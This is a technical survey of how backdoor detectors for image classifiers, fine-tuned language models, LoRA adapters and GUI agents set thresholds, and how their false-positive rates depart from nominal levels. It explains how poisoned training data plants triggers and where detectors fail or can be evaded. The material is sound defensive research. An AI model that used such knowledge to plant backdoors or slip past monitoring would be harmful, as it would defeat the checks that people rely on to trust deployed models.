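A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, usually acquire backdoors through poisoned training data. The attacker stamps a small mark on some training images and relabels them as a chosen target class. The trained classifier then assigns almost any image with the mark to that class. It handles ordinary images as well as a clean classifier does, so testing it on them does not reveal the backdoor.

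Here the inspector is testing a whole model, and often has only that one, perhaps downloaded from the internet, without its training data. There is no reference sample of clean classifiers for the same task, and an inspector who had a trustworthy classifier could use it instead of the suspect one. One family of detectors therefore estimates the null distribution from the suspect model itself. These detectors compute a statistic for each class, or for each pair of classes, and use the unremarkable values to infer how an unattacked class behaves. The three best known date from 2019 to 2022, and later tests found that all three have false-positive rates above their nominal rates.

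Conformal ranking of a model's classes against one another cannot distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, because some class always has the most extreme statistic. In a ten-class model, that class always gets a p-value of 1/10. The detector has to measure how far the most extreme class is from the others, which requires an assumption about the shape of the null distribution.

### Neural Cleanse and the median absolute deviation

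In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, proposed looking for a class that is suspiciously easy to reach. For each class t, their detector searches for the smallest trigger that sends images of all the other classes to t. A trigger consists of a colour pattern Δ and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Stamping it on an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ,

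so the trigger replaces a pixel where the mask is 1 and leaves it alone where the mask is 0. The search minimises the classifier's error in assigning the stamped images to t, plus a penalty λ|m|, where |m| is the sum of the mask values and measures the trigger's size. The program adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99% of clean images end up in class t. If t is the target of a backdoor, a trigger no larger than the attacker's should be enough.

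The detector then looks for an unusually small trigger. It takes the median of the sizes, measures how far each size is from the median, and takes the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD). The anomaly index of a class is

|size − median| / (1.4826 · MAD).

Half of all values from a normal distribution lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so multiplying the MAD by 1/0.6745 = 1.4826 estimates the standard deviation. Unlike the usual estimate, this one barely changes if one or two values are extreme. The detector flags a class if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index exceeds 2. For example, if the median size is 60 pixels and the MAD is 10, a 20-pixel trigger has an index of 40/14.8 = 2.7.

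Wang and colleagues say that a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. That figure is 1 minus a p-value, because a normal variable falls more than two standard deviations from its mean 4.6% of the time, or 2.3% on the low side alone. The probability that the class has a backdoor is different because it also depends on how common backdoors are. The 95% figure also applies to a single class, although the detector examines all of them.

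In the original tests, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and all five clean models stayed below 2. Five clean models are too few to estimate the false-positive rate well, since a detector that flags 45% of clean models would still pass all five about one time in twenty. The backdoored models also help test the false-positive rate, because most of their classes were not targets. In a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, the rule wrongly flagged 23 classes, or 1.8%, close to the 2.3% that a normal distribution predicts. In another with 2,622 classes, it wrongly flagged one, or 0.04%. Trigger sizes cannot be negative and their distribution is skewed, as the paper acknowledges, so the cut-off of 2 gives different false-positive rates in different models.

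### The null distribution of a maximum

An inspector who looks at many classes and reports the most extreme needs the null distribution of the most extreme value. Physicists call this problem the look-elsewhere effect. Suppose that a clean model has K independent statistics, all with the continuous distribution function G, and that high values are suspicious. The largest is at or below x exactly when all K are, so

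P(max ≤ x) = G(x)^K.

Applying the probability integral transform to the maximum gives the p-value

p = 1 − G(max)^K.

If the most extreme class has a single-class p-value of 0.01, then G(max) = 0.99, and with ten classes the corrected p-value is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 0.096. The first three rows below correspond to a ten-class dataset (10 statistics), a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes (43 statistics), and all ordered pairs of ten classes (90 statistics).

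| Statistics examined | Corrected value of a single p of 1% | Single p needed for a 5% rate per model | Chance that a normal statistic falls below −2 somewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.51% | 21% |
| 43 | 35% | 0.12% | 63% |
| 90 | 60% | 0.057% | 87% |
| 200 | 87% | 0.026% | 99% |

Neural Cleanse does not make this correction. The last column shows the false-positive rate its cut-off would give if trigger sizes were normally distributed and the median and MAD were exact.

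### PT-RED

*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) built the correction into a detector that later papers call PT-RED. The detector examines ordered pairs of classes, because a backdoor may affect images from only one source class. For each source class s and target class t, it searches for a small change to the pixel values that, added to every available image of s, makes the classifier label at least 80% of them as t. The statistic is the reciprocal of the change's size, so an attacked pair should have an unusually large value.

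With K classes there are K(K − 1) source-target pairs, or 90 for ten classes. An attack on one target class can affect at most K − 1 of them, one for each source class. PT-RED therefore sets aside the K − 1 largest values and estimates the null distribution from the remaining (K − 1)², or 81 for ten classes. It assumes the null is a Gamma distribution, a flexible family for positive quantities with a long right tail.

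Fitting a Gamma curve to the 81 values as if they were the whole sample would make the tail too short, because in a clean model the nine missing values are ordinary ones that happen to be large. PT-RED instead fits the distribution of a value given that it lies below the smallest of the nine, and then extends the same Gamma curve to the right. The p-value is

p = 1 − G(max)^(K(K−1)),

with an exponent of 90 for ten classes, and the detector raises an alarm if p is below 0.05.

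When the researchers fitted the null distribution to all 90 values instead of setting some aside, detection rates for three kinds of attack fell from 92–100% to 44–52%. The backdoor had widened the null distribution, so it stood out less.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, PT-RED flagged none of 25 clean models at the 5% level or even at the 20% level. If the p-values were uniform, it would flag none at 20% only 0.4% of the time. The p-values averaged 0.59 instead of 0.5, which Xiang, Miller and Kesidis attribute to the clean statistics having a shorter right tail than the fitted Gamma curve. For these models, the poor fit made false positives less frequent than the chosen level.

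### MM-BD

Both detectors have to guess whether the attacker applies the trigger by overwriting pixels or by adding to them. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) avoids this guess by looking at the classifier's outputs. A classifier computes a number called a logit for each class and chooses the class with the highest logit. For each class, MM-BD searches over all possible images, including ones that look like noise, for the largest margin between that class's logit and the highest of the others. The method needs no clean images. It starts the search from 30 random images and keeps the largest margin it finds.

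A backdoor should give its target class an abnormally large maximum margin, because exactly the same pattern appears many times in training and the classifier overfits to it. The paper illustrates this with a linear classifier that classifies every training image correctly with a margin of at least τ. On a clean image of the source class, the source logit exceeds the target logit by at least τ. When the attacker adds the trigger, the target logit must exceed the source logit by at least τ, so the trigger alone must shift the difference between the two logits by at least 2τ.

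MM-BD sets aside the largest of the K margins, fits a Gamma distribution H to the other K − 1, and computes

p = 1 − H(max)^(K−1).

The check raises an alarm if p is below 0.05. The exponent is K − 1, although on a clean model the statistic is the largest of K values. If H were the true null distribution, using K − 1 instead of K would raise the FPR for ten classes only from 5% to 5.5%.

The realised rates were higher on some datasets. MM-BD flagged 4 of 30 clean CIFAR-10 models (13.3%) and 3 of 30 on GTSRB (10%), a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. It flagged none of 30 on CIFAR-100 and none of 10 on TinyImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes. Four false alarms in 30 could be bad luck, as a true 5% rate would produce at least that many 6% of the time. But the rate hardly responded to stricter levels. In a tally over all the CIFAR-10 models, which gives a slightly different figure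 at 5%, the results were:

| Nominal FPR | Realised FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.3% | 91.3% |
| 2% | 11.3% | 88.0% |
| 1% | 6.7% | 85.3% |
| 0.5% | 0% | 82.3% |

Wang, Xiang and colleagues point out that an operator can choose a stricter level and lose few detections. The table supports this, but finding out which level was strict enough required a collection of known clean models, and the method is meant for inspectors who have no such models.

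### Which assumptions fail

The formula for the maximum requires independent statistics, but a classifier's statistics are not independent. In PT-RED's tests, a trigger planted for one source class often also redirected images of other classes to the target, so the statistics for pairs with the same target are correlated. Whatever the dependence, the chance that at least one of K statistics crosses a threshold is at most K times the chance for one. For ten statistics and a 5% rule, that limit is 10 × 0.51%, or 5.1%. If all ten were copies of one another, the rate would be about 0.5%. With a known null, dependence can therefore make the detector too cautious but can raise the FPR only slightly above the nominal rate. Dependence is a more serious problem when fitting the null, because 81 related values contain less information about it than 81 independent ones.

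Estimating the null distribution from a few points does far more damage. With ten classes, MM-BD's 5% rule sets the threshold at the margin that an unattacked class would exceed once in 176 cases, but estimates it from only nine margins. PT-RED uses a value that would be exceeded once in 1,755 cases and estimates it from 81 points. Both thresholds lie well beyond the data, so they depend mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution.

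MM-BD also fits its curve to the nine smaller margins as though they were a complete sample, without PT-RED's adjustment for the missing one. The effect can be calculated exactly if the statistics of clean models are independent exponential values and the inspector drops the largest, estimates the mean from the rest and applies MM-BD's formula at 5%. The rule then flags 16.8% of clean models with ten classes, 8.4% with 43 and 6.7% with 100. With ten classes, keeping the largest value in the fit and using an exponent of ten lowers the rate to 1.2%, but the test could then miss a real backdoor, as in PT-RED's experiment. Real margins may not be exponential, and a Gamma curve has two parameters to estimate instead of one, but the example reproduces the excess on CIFAR-10 and its disappearance on CIFAR-100.

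A shortage of margins does not explain the result on GTSRB, where MM-BD had 42 margins and still flagged 10% of clean models. The remaining assumption is that the statistics for a clean model's classes all come from the same distribution. GTSRB has many more images of some signs than of others, and Wang, Xiang and colleagues suspect that this imbalance causes the false alarms. They trained clean models with extra images of trucks and found that MM-BD tolerated a moderate surplus but raised false alarms when the surplus was large. In another test, they trained a clean model with an added term that rewarded a large margin for one class. MM-BD gave it a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹, which is strong evidence that one class differs from the others but does not show that a backdoor is the cause.

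Some clean classifiers have irregularities similar to those a backdoor causes. Classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds can contain "intrinsic" backdoors, which are patterns that change the predicted class of many inputs even though nobody planted them. MM-BD flagged 2 of 10 clean point-cloud classifiers. PT-RED can produce false positives when two classes look alike, because a small change is enough to turn one into the other. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis offer a correction for pairs that the classifier already confuses, but they note that a classifier may rarely confuse two very similar classes.

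Comparing the classes with one another cannot work if the attacker makes every class the target of some other class, because no unattacked class is left to provide a null distribution.

### False positives in later tests

Later papers tested these detectors on new sets of clean models, usually as baselines for their own detectors. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023), whose detector compares a suspect model with known clean ones, found that Neural Cleanse flagged 20% of clean models on GTSRB, 40% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 20% on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse detected 68% of backdoored models, averaged over nine combinations of dataset and trigger. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) tested all three detectors on ten clean models per dataset, running each detector five times per model because the searches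 start from random points. The table gives the share of clean models, or of runs on them, that each test flagged.

| Detector | Test | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Xiang, Miller and Kesidis | 4–28% | – | – |
| Neural Cleanse | Wang, Xiang and colleagues | 43% | 33% | CIFAR-100 47%, TinyImageNet 70% |
| Neural Cleanse | Xiang, Xiong and Li | 20% | 20% | SVHN 40% |
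| Neural Cleanse | Yang and colleagues | 28% | 38% | TinyImageNet (40 classes) 90% |
| PT-RED | Xiang, Miller and Kesidis | 0% | – | – |
| PT-RED | Wang, Xiang and colleagues | 23% | 33% | CIFAR-100 10%, TinyImageNet 0% |
| PT-RED | Yang and colleagues | 38% | 58% | TinyImageNet (40 classes) 0% |
| MM-BD | Wang, Xiang and colleagues | 13% | 10% | CIFAR-100 0%, TinyImageNet 0% |
| MM-BD | Yang and colleagues | 14% | 24% | TinyImageNet (40 classes) 22% |

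The range in the first row covers four settings of Neural Cleanse, and the default gave 16%. The tests are small and use different network designs. Wang, Xiang and colleagues also adjusted the rival detectors' thresholds and used a simplified PT-RED on the datasets with many classes. All four papers come from one circle of researchers with their own detectors to promote, but the poor later results for PT-RED and MM-BD come from the detectors' own inventors, which makes them more credible. On CIFAR-10, PT-RED went from no false alarms to 23% and then 38% at the same nominal 5%, so a clean record on one set of models guarantees little about another.

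Yang and colleagues trace many false alarms to classes that are naturally distinctive. A class's statistic reflects its ordinary features as well as any trigger, so a distinctive class can have an extreme value even in a clean model. They use ten clean images per class to learn which internal features the class normally relies on, then penalise the search for using those features. The resulting statistic should be small for an unattacked class and large for a backdoor's target class.

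With this change, MM-BD's FPR fell from 14% to 4% on CIFAR-10, from 24% to 14% on GTSRB and from 22% to 12% on TinyImageNet, and it detected most kinds of attack more often. The change helped the other two detectors less. PT-RED still flagged 28% of clean runs on CIFAR-10 and 34% on GTSRB, and Neural Cleanse still flagged 30% on CIFAR-10, 26% on GTSRB and 72% on TinyImageNet.

Newer detectors also flag many clean models. In the same tests, UNICORN flagged 48% of clean runs on CIFAR-10, and BTI-DBF flagged every clean model until Yang and colleagues gave it a threshold. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes a check that makes two short lists of suspect classes and flags the model if the lists overlap. The check flagged 12 of 48 clean models. False alarms were rarer on datasets with many classes, where the lists are less likely to share a class by chance.

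## Backdoor checks that compare a model with known clean models

An inspector can also estimate the null distribution from models known to be clean. Each calibration item is then a whole model, and the inspector ranks the suspect model's score among theirs. The ranking argument for conformal p-values still applies, so the inspector needs no formula for the tail. But the clean models must score the way harmless models in circulation do, and each one requires a training run. Thresholds in this field are based on anywhere from one clean model to about a hundred.

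### Local dominant probability

CBD (certified backdoor detector) gives each image classifier a single score. Xiang and colleagues start from the idea that a practical trigger slightly changes an image and still works if the image is noisy. A backdoored classifier then assigns an image with the trigger, and most noisy copies of that image, to the attacker's target class. Since the original image is close to the one with the trigger, the classifier assigns many noisy copies of the original to that class too.

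To measure this, CBD takes one correctly classified image from each of the K classes and makes 1,024 copies of each, adding random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Let pⱼ(xₖ) be the share of copies of the image from class k that the classifier assigns to class j. The score is the local dominant probability (LDP),

s = maxⱼ (1/K) · Σₖ pⱼ(xₖ),

which is the average share of the class that attracts the most copies. It cannot be lower than 1/K. If a classifier with four classes keeps every noisy copy in its original class, the LDP is 0.25. If a backdoor pulls 30% of the copies from the other three classes into the target class, the LDP is (3 × 0.3 + 1)/4, or 0.475.

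Every classifier scores 1/K if there is too little noise, and even clean ones can score close to 1 if there is too much. CBD therefore raises the noise level σ until a set of clean models assigns, on average, fewer than 10% of the noisy copies to their original class. This step needs no backdoored examples. CBD misses triggers that noise destroys, such as those of the WaNet attack, which warps each image in a subtly different way.

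### Shadow models and the adjusted p-value

The inspector has no clean classifier as good as the suspect, but CBD assumes that they have a small set of clean images. The inspector uses these images to train shadow models, which are clean classifiers with the same architecture as the suspect. Xiang and colleagues set aside 5,000 images for each of GTSRB, SVHN and CIFAR-10 and trained 100 shadow models per dataset, which takes about an hour on one graphics card. For TinyImageNet, they used 10,000 images and trained 50 shadow models, which takes about 34 hours.

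Classifiers trained on so few images vary a lot, and some have a very high LDP even though they are clean. These raise the threshold and let backdoored models pass. CBD therefore allows the inspector to treat the m largest of the N calibration scores as outliers. If b calibration scores are below the suspect's, the adjusted p-value is

q = 1 − (1 + min(b, N − m)) / (N − m + 1),

and CBD raises an alarm if q is at most α, normally 5%.

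With m = 0, this simplifies to a/(N + 1), where a is the number of calibration scores at or above the suspect's. The usual conformal p-value is (a + 1)/(N + 1), so CBD leaves out the 1 that counts the suspect itself. With 100 shadow models and α = 5%, its threshold is the sixth-highest score instead of the fifth-highest. If real clean models score like shadow models, the average FPR is 6/101, or 5.9%, instead of 5.0%. The omission matters more when there are few shadow models. With ten, the usual p-value cannot fall below 1/11, so a 5% rule never flags anything. CBD flags any model that outscores all ten, which would include an average of one in 11 clean models.

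### The bound on the false-positive rate

Xiang and colleagues prove a bound on CBD's FPR under two assumptions. The first is that the shadow models' scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution. The second, called first-order stochastic dominance, is that a shadow model's score is at least as likely as a real clean model's to exceed any given threshold. Dominance implies that the realised FPR is no higher than the share of all possible shadow models whose scores would exceed the threshold. That share follows the Beta law when the threshold is set at a calibration score.

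If l is α(N − m + 1) rounded down, the threshold is the (m + l + 1)-th highest calibration score and the bound is a Beta(m + l + 1, N − m − l) variable. With N = 100, α = 5% and m = 20, α(N − m + 1) is 4.05, so l is 4. The threshold is then the 25th-highest score, and the bound is Beta(25, 76), which has a mean of 25/101, or 24.8%, about five times the nominal rate.

The increase comes from discarding scores that real clean models may also have. If real clean models score like shadow models, about 20% of them fall in the discarded range. The rule flags these and about 5% of the other 80%, or 24% in total. Training more shadow models brings the realised rate closer to 24% but does not lower that figure.

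The table compares the bound with the measured rates for 100 shadow models. The TPR is an average over three datasets and three kinds of trigger, with 20 backdoored models for each combination.

| Scores discarded | Mean of bound | Central 95% of bound | FPR, GTSRB | FPR, SVHN | FPR, CIFAR-10 | Average TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9% | 2.2% to 11.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| 10 | 14.9% | 8.7% to 22.4% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 86% |
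| 20 | 24.8% | 16.9% to 33.6% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 89% |

On CIFAR-10, discarding 20 scores raised the average TPR from 65% to 78% and the FPR from 0% to 25%, which is close to the bound. On GTSRB and SVHN, it raised the TPR by ten percentage points without causing false alarms, which suggests that real clean models score well below shadow models on those datasets.

The paper does not state how many clean models it used to measure these false-positive rates, but the rates are all multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 models per dataset. If so, at 95% confidence, zero false alarms is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, and five false alarms with a true rate between 9% and 49%.

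In another experiment, Xiang and colleagues tested 50 clean models and 50 models backdoored with faint random triggers for each dataset. CBD flagged none of the clean models on GTSRB or SVHN, three on CIFAR-10 and five on TinyImageNet. It detected all of the backdoored models on GTSRB and SVHN, 98% on CIFAR-10 and 72% on TinyImageNet. These figures are for the values of σ and m that guaranteed the most detections, and an inspector would need backdoored models to identify those values.

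The guarantee in CBD's name concerns detection. Let S be the threshold, Δ the largest distance between an image and its stamped version, and π the smallest share of noisy copies of a stamped image that land in the target class. CBD is certain to raise an alarm if

Δ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(1 − S) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)),

where Φ⁻¹ gives the quantiles of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 1, π = 90% and S = 0.5, this covers triggers with Δ below 1.28. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 extends the limit to 1.53. In the experiment in the table, discarding 20 scores raised the share of attacks with guaranteed detection from 50% to 61%. A detector that always raises an alarm would guarantee every detection, so Xiang and colleagues argue that such a guarantee needs an accompanying bound on the FPR.

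### Do shadow models score high enough?

The bound depends on shadow models scoring at least as high as real clean ones. The most direct evidence for this is that Xiang and colleagues compared the two groups' scores on all four datasets and found that the shadow models' distribution clearly dominated. They also prove that, for a simple classifier with two equally common classes, moving the decision boundary further from its best position, in the direction that favours the already dominant class, raises the expected LDP. Shadow models have less data, so their boundaries are likely to be worse. But the theorem covers only the average LDP, while the bound requires dominance at every threshold.

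A third check tests the Beta formula but not dominance. Xiang and colleagues trained 300 shadow models on GTSRB, repeatedly drew 25, 50 or 100 of them for calibration, and measured the FPR on the rest. The rates stayed within the bound, as they should when the calibration and test models come from the same population.

If dominance fails, the bound no longer holds. Dominance could fail if the suspect's developer used a training method that makes the classifier more sensitive to noise than the inspector's shadow models are. Suppose scores are normally distributed and real clean models score, on average, half a standard deviation higher than shadow models. A threshold that 5.9% of shadow models exceed would then flag 14.5% of real clean models, and one that 24.8% of shadow models exceed would flag 43%.

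Unequal class sizes are one possible cause, since they seem to have produced false alarms in MM-BD. To test this, Xiang and colleagues trained 20 clean SVHN models on balanced data and 20 with 4,400 extra images in one class. The average LDP was 0.445 for the balanced group and 0.429 for the unbalanced group, so the imbalance did not noticeably raise it. But with only 20 models per group, the test could have missed an increase of up to about half a standard deviation.

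Using worse shadow models lowers the FPR but makes the check miss more backdoors. When Xiang and colleagues trained the shadow models on only 100 images per class and discarded 20 scores, the FPR on CIFAR-10 fell from 25% to 0%, but the TPR for small-patch triggers fell from 75% to 35%.

Using ten shadow models instead of 100 hardly changed the measured performance, but it weakened the guarantee considerably. With the top fifth still discarded, the FPR on CIFAR-10 remained 25% and the TPR for small-patch triggers rose to 85%. The bound becomes Beta(3, 8), whose central 95% runs from 7% to 56%, so an inspector has little idea what FPR to expect.

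### Reading the weights of a fine-tuned language model

Clean comparison models are harder to obtain for language models, which cost more to train. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a check that needs only a handful of them. The suspect model is fine-tuned, meaning it is a base model trained further for a particular task. The auditor has the base model and several clean models fine-tuned from it. The method never runs the suspect model, which might do something harmful.

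The method subtracts the weights of a clean reference model from the suspect's. For each token in the vocabulary, it multiplies this difference by the base model's internal representation of the token and measures the size of the result. A token that the fine-tuning taught the model to respond to should give a large value. Raw values don't reliably identify these tokens because many tokens score high in every model fine-tuned from the same base. The values had a correlation of 0.78 between two unrelated clean models.

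Khilar therefore compares every clean model with every other and computes the mean and standard deviation of each token's value over these pairs. This requires the reference and at least five other clean models, which give ten pairs. The detector then converts the suspect's value to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the clean mean. It repeats the calculation at several places in the early layers and keeps the highest z-score of any token.

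The score is the largest of hundreds of thousands of z-scores, and their standard deviations come from a few pairs that share the same models, so an auditor cannot take the threshold from a table of the normal distribution. The highest z-score from a clean model ranged from 0.9 to 14.7, depending on the place in the network. Khilar instead sets the threshold at the largest score among clean models that contributed to neither the null nor the reference.

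By the ranking argument, a new clean model exceeds the highest of n held-out scores with probability 1/(n + 1), averaged over the choice of held-out models. For one particular set, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the FPR is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

| Held-out clean models | Average FPR | FPR certified with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 6 | 14% | 39% |
| 19 | 5% | 15% |
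| 59 | 1.7% | 5% |
| 299 | 0.3% | 1% |

Khilar uses a single held-out clean model to set the threshold for Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of three base models, which provides almost no evidence about the false-positive rate. The paper does not give the number of held-out clean models for the other two, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium.

The detector flagged every backdoored model in the study. Scores were 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold on SmolLM2 and 1.96 to 6.95 times on GPT-2, so an auditor could raise either threshold by half and still flag every backdoored model. On Qwen, the lowest score was 1.34 times the threshold. At a single place in the network, the highest z-scores of two clean models differed by a factor of 2.3 to 3.0, so Qwen's margin could easily disappear with a different held-out model.

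Khilar at first measured false positives only on clean models trained with the same recipe as the calibration models. In a later test, the detector flagged two of six clean models, which scored 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold. Both had been fine-tuned at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. They probably scored high because their weights had changed less than the reference model's, so subtracting the reference left mostly the reference's own changes. The null distribution contains only differences between models whose weights had changed by similar amounts.

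The remedy is to rescale each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models before subtracting. With rescaling, the detector flagged none of the six clean models and still caught every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects. But zero false alarms in six models is compatible with an FPR of up to 39%, and the problem had been discovered on these same six models. Rescaling also corrects only the size of the changes, and clean models could differ from the calibration set in other ways.

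An auditor can check an alarm because the method reports the token with the highest score. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on SmolLM2 and GPT-2, that token was part of the trigger. An auditor willing to run the suspect model in isolation can try the token and see whether the model misbehaves.

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) found a more extreme mismatch. A LoRA adapter is a small set of weights added to modify a language model, and its rank determines how many weights it has. Lelle scored adapters by how unevenly their changes were spread across the parts of the model. At each of ranks 8, 16 and 32, this score separated clean adapters from backdoored ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Yet the threshold that gave no false positives at rank 16 flagged every clean adapter at rank 32 and caught no backdoored ones at rank 8.

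The inspector can read an adapter's rank from its configuration file and use a separate threshold for each rank. Lelle found another failure, which recalibration could not fix. When the base model had 7 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion, the AUROC fell from 1 to 0.65, because random differences between training runs affected the score more than the poisoning did.

### Thresholds chosen with poisoned examples

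Some inspectors train backdoored models as well as clean ones and choose the threshold that best separates the two groups. A common criterion is Youden's index,

J = TPR − FPR,

which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Maximising J does not fix the FPR, because the best threshold depends on how the backdoored examples score. Suppose that clean scores are exponential with mean 1 and backdoored scores are exponential with a higher mean. The clean models are identical in every row below, but the FPR changes by a factor of six.

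| Mean score of backdoored models | Threshold that maximises J | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.39 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 2.01 | 13% | 67% |
| 20 | 3.15 | 4% | 85% |

J also ignores the base rate. It gives equal weight to a percentage point of FPR and a percentage point of TPR. If 1% of models have backdoors, this is the right balance only when missing a backdoor does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm.

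*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner et al., 2025) uses Youden's index to test companies that train models for customers. In the scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as a customer, orders an image classifier and checks whether the company has added a semantic backdoor. Such a backdoor makes the classifier assign unrelated natural images to a class, for example by labelling pictures of fruit as horses, without a fixed pattern as the trigger.

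The authority knows the training data and the recipe, so it can train 14 clean and 14 poisoned models. It scores a model by its median distance from the clean models, where distance measures how differently two models respond to a set of images. With ordinary test images, J was 0.86 for standard models on both main datasets. For models trained to resist small adversarial changes to their inputs, at two strengths per dataset, J was 1 in three of the four groups and 0.86 in the fourth.

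A J of 0.86 means two errors in 28 models. The FPR is 14% if both are false alarms and 0% if both are missed backdoors. Even a perfect result is consistent with a true FPR of up to 19%, because only 14 of the models are clean. Berta and colleagues also chose their preferred distance measure after comparing many combinations on these same models, which biases the reported results in the check's favour. In a harder test on 25 new clean and 25 new poisoned models, some of them trained to evade the check, the best J was 0.72, which means seven errors and an FPR between 0% and 28%.

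Berta and colleagues point out that an authority could replace J with a criterion that suits its priorities. They also note that a company could set off the alarm without planting a backdoor if it trains for fewer epochs than agreed. They do not necessarily consider this a flaw, since the customer has received a worse model than the one ordered.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three families of language model. They used four fifths of these to fit a detector and the rest to set its threshold. If the highest clean score in the second group is below the lowest poisoned score, the threshold goes a quarter of the way up the gap between them. If the clean and poisoned scores overlap, the threshold is the one that maximises Youden's index.

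The groups separated for all three families, and in each family the detector flagged all of the poisoned adapters and none of 50 new clean ones. No false alarms in 50 limits the FPR to about 6% with 95% confidence. The ranking argument gives a further limit. Because the threshold lies above the scores of about 80 clean adapters that were not used to fit the detector, a new clean adapter from the same population exceeds it with an average probability of at most about 1 in 81. This limit depends only on the clean adapters' scores, and it would not hold if the groups overlapped and the threshold came from J. It also applies only to adapters like those in the calibration set. The 50 clean test adapters came from four of the eight datasets used for calibration and had the same rank as the calibration adapters.

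## Screening inputs and training data for backdoor triggers

A company that must keep using a model it doesn't trust, or train one on data from strangers, can check each input or training example for a backdoor trigger. Clean examples are much easier to get than clean models, so the company can estimate the null distribution from the scores of hundreds of clean examples. Many detectors still set their thresholds using an assumed distribution or a rule of thumb.

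### Older rules for the cut-off

STRIP, which Gao, Xu and colleagues published in 2019, blends each incoming image with several clean ones and records the classes the model predicts for the blends. For a clean image the predictions vary, so their entropy, a measure of unpredictability, is high. If the image contains a trigger, the model keeps predicting the same class, so the entropy is low. The operator fits a normal curve to the entropies of clean images and sets the threshold at the percentile that matches the intended false-positive rate. For a 1% rate, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean.

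The rule gives a 1% false-positive rate only if the clean entropies are normally distributed. If their lower tail is exponential, with the same mean and standard deviation, the rate is 3.6%, and a nominal 0.1% becomes 1.7%. If the distribution is uniform, the rule flags nothing. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, ran STRIP with its recommended settings on CIFAR-10 models with ten kinds of backdoor and both balanced and unbalanced classes, and measured false-positive rates between 0.5% and 33.8%.

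Filters for training data often have no clean sample to fit, so they set the cut-off using the suspect data. One option is to flag everything more than two standard deviations above the mean, which would give an FPR of 2.3% if the scores were normally distributed. But poisoned examples shift the mean and widen the spread. Suppose clean scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every poisoned example scores 6. If 5% of the data are poisoned, the cut-off rises to 3.6 and the FPR falls to 0.02%. If 20% are poisoned, the cut-off is 6.3 and the filter misses every poisoned example.

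The operator can instead assume a poisoning rate. Spectral Signatures, a 2018 method by Tran, Li and Madry, removes the examples with the highest anomaly scores, up to 1.5 times the number the operator believes could be poisoned. In a class of 5,000 images with 250 assumed poisoned, it removes 375. If the guess is right and the filter catches all 250, it also discards 125 clean images, an FPR of 2.6%. If the class is clean, all 375 are false positives and the FPR is 7.5%. The FPR therefore depends on the guess and on how well the filter works, so the operator cannot set it directly.

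*BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) screens inputs to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It compares an image's similarity to accurate descriptions of each class with its similarity to the class name followed by an unrelated sentence. The difference, summed over all classes, is smaller for images with a trigger, so the detector flags an image if the sum is below a threshold. Niu and colleagues choose the threshold empirically and report AUROC, which ranged from 0.930 to 0.993 in their main comparison on ImageNet and fell as low as 0.896 for a version of CLIP trained on less data. One simple empirical choice is to set the threshold at the most extreme of n clean scores, which implies an average FPR of 1/(n + 1). Khilar uses the same rule for fine-tuned models.

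### IDEA's score

*IDEA* (Kou, Hou et al., 2026) uses a conformal threshold instead. It monitors AI agents that operate a phone or computer through its graphical interface. At each step, the agent receives an instruction and a screenshot and chooses an action, such as where to click. If the agent is backdoored, a trigger on the screen makes it perform the attacker's action. IDEA checks each step before the agent acts and sends flagged steps to a person.

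On a clean step, the instruction should determine the action. IDEA tests this by measuring how much a change in the input changes the agent's decision state, the 2,048 numbers from which the agent computes the start of its action. It first substitutes up to four other instructions, such as one to click a different button, and takes the median change in the state. It then blurs up to four regions of the screenshot, one at a time, and takes the largest change. If a trigger determines the action instead, a new instruction should change the state less than usual, or blurring a region should change it more than usual.

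What is usual depends on the screen, because both movements are larger when the state is already far from the clean average. IDEA therefore fits two straight lines to clean steps, on logarithmic scales, to predict each movement from that distance. Let u be the amount by which the effect of blurring exceeds its prediction, and v the amount by which the effect of new instructions falls short, both in standard deviations. The score is

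ρ = √(max(u, 0)² + max(v, 0)²),

so either sign is enough to raise it, and neither can cancel the other.

IDEA computes ρ only for steps whose state is farther from the clean average than the states of about 95% of clean steps. All other steps get a score of minus infinity. This gate saves time and keeps ordinary screens from raising the threshold.

### Separate data for the score and the threshold

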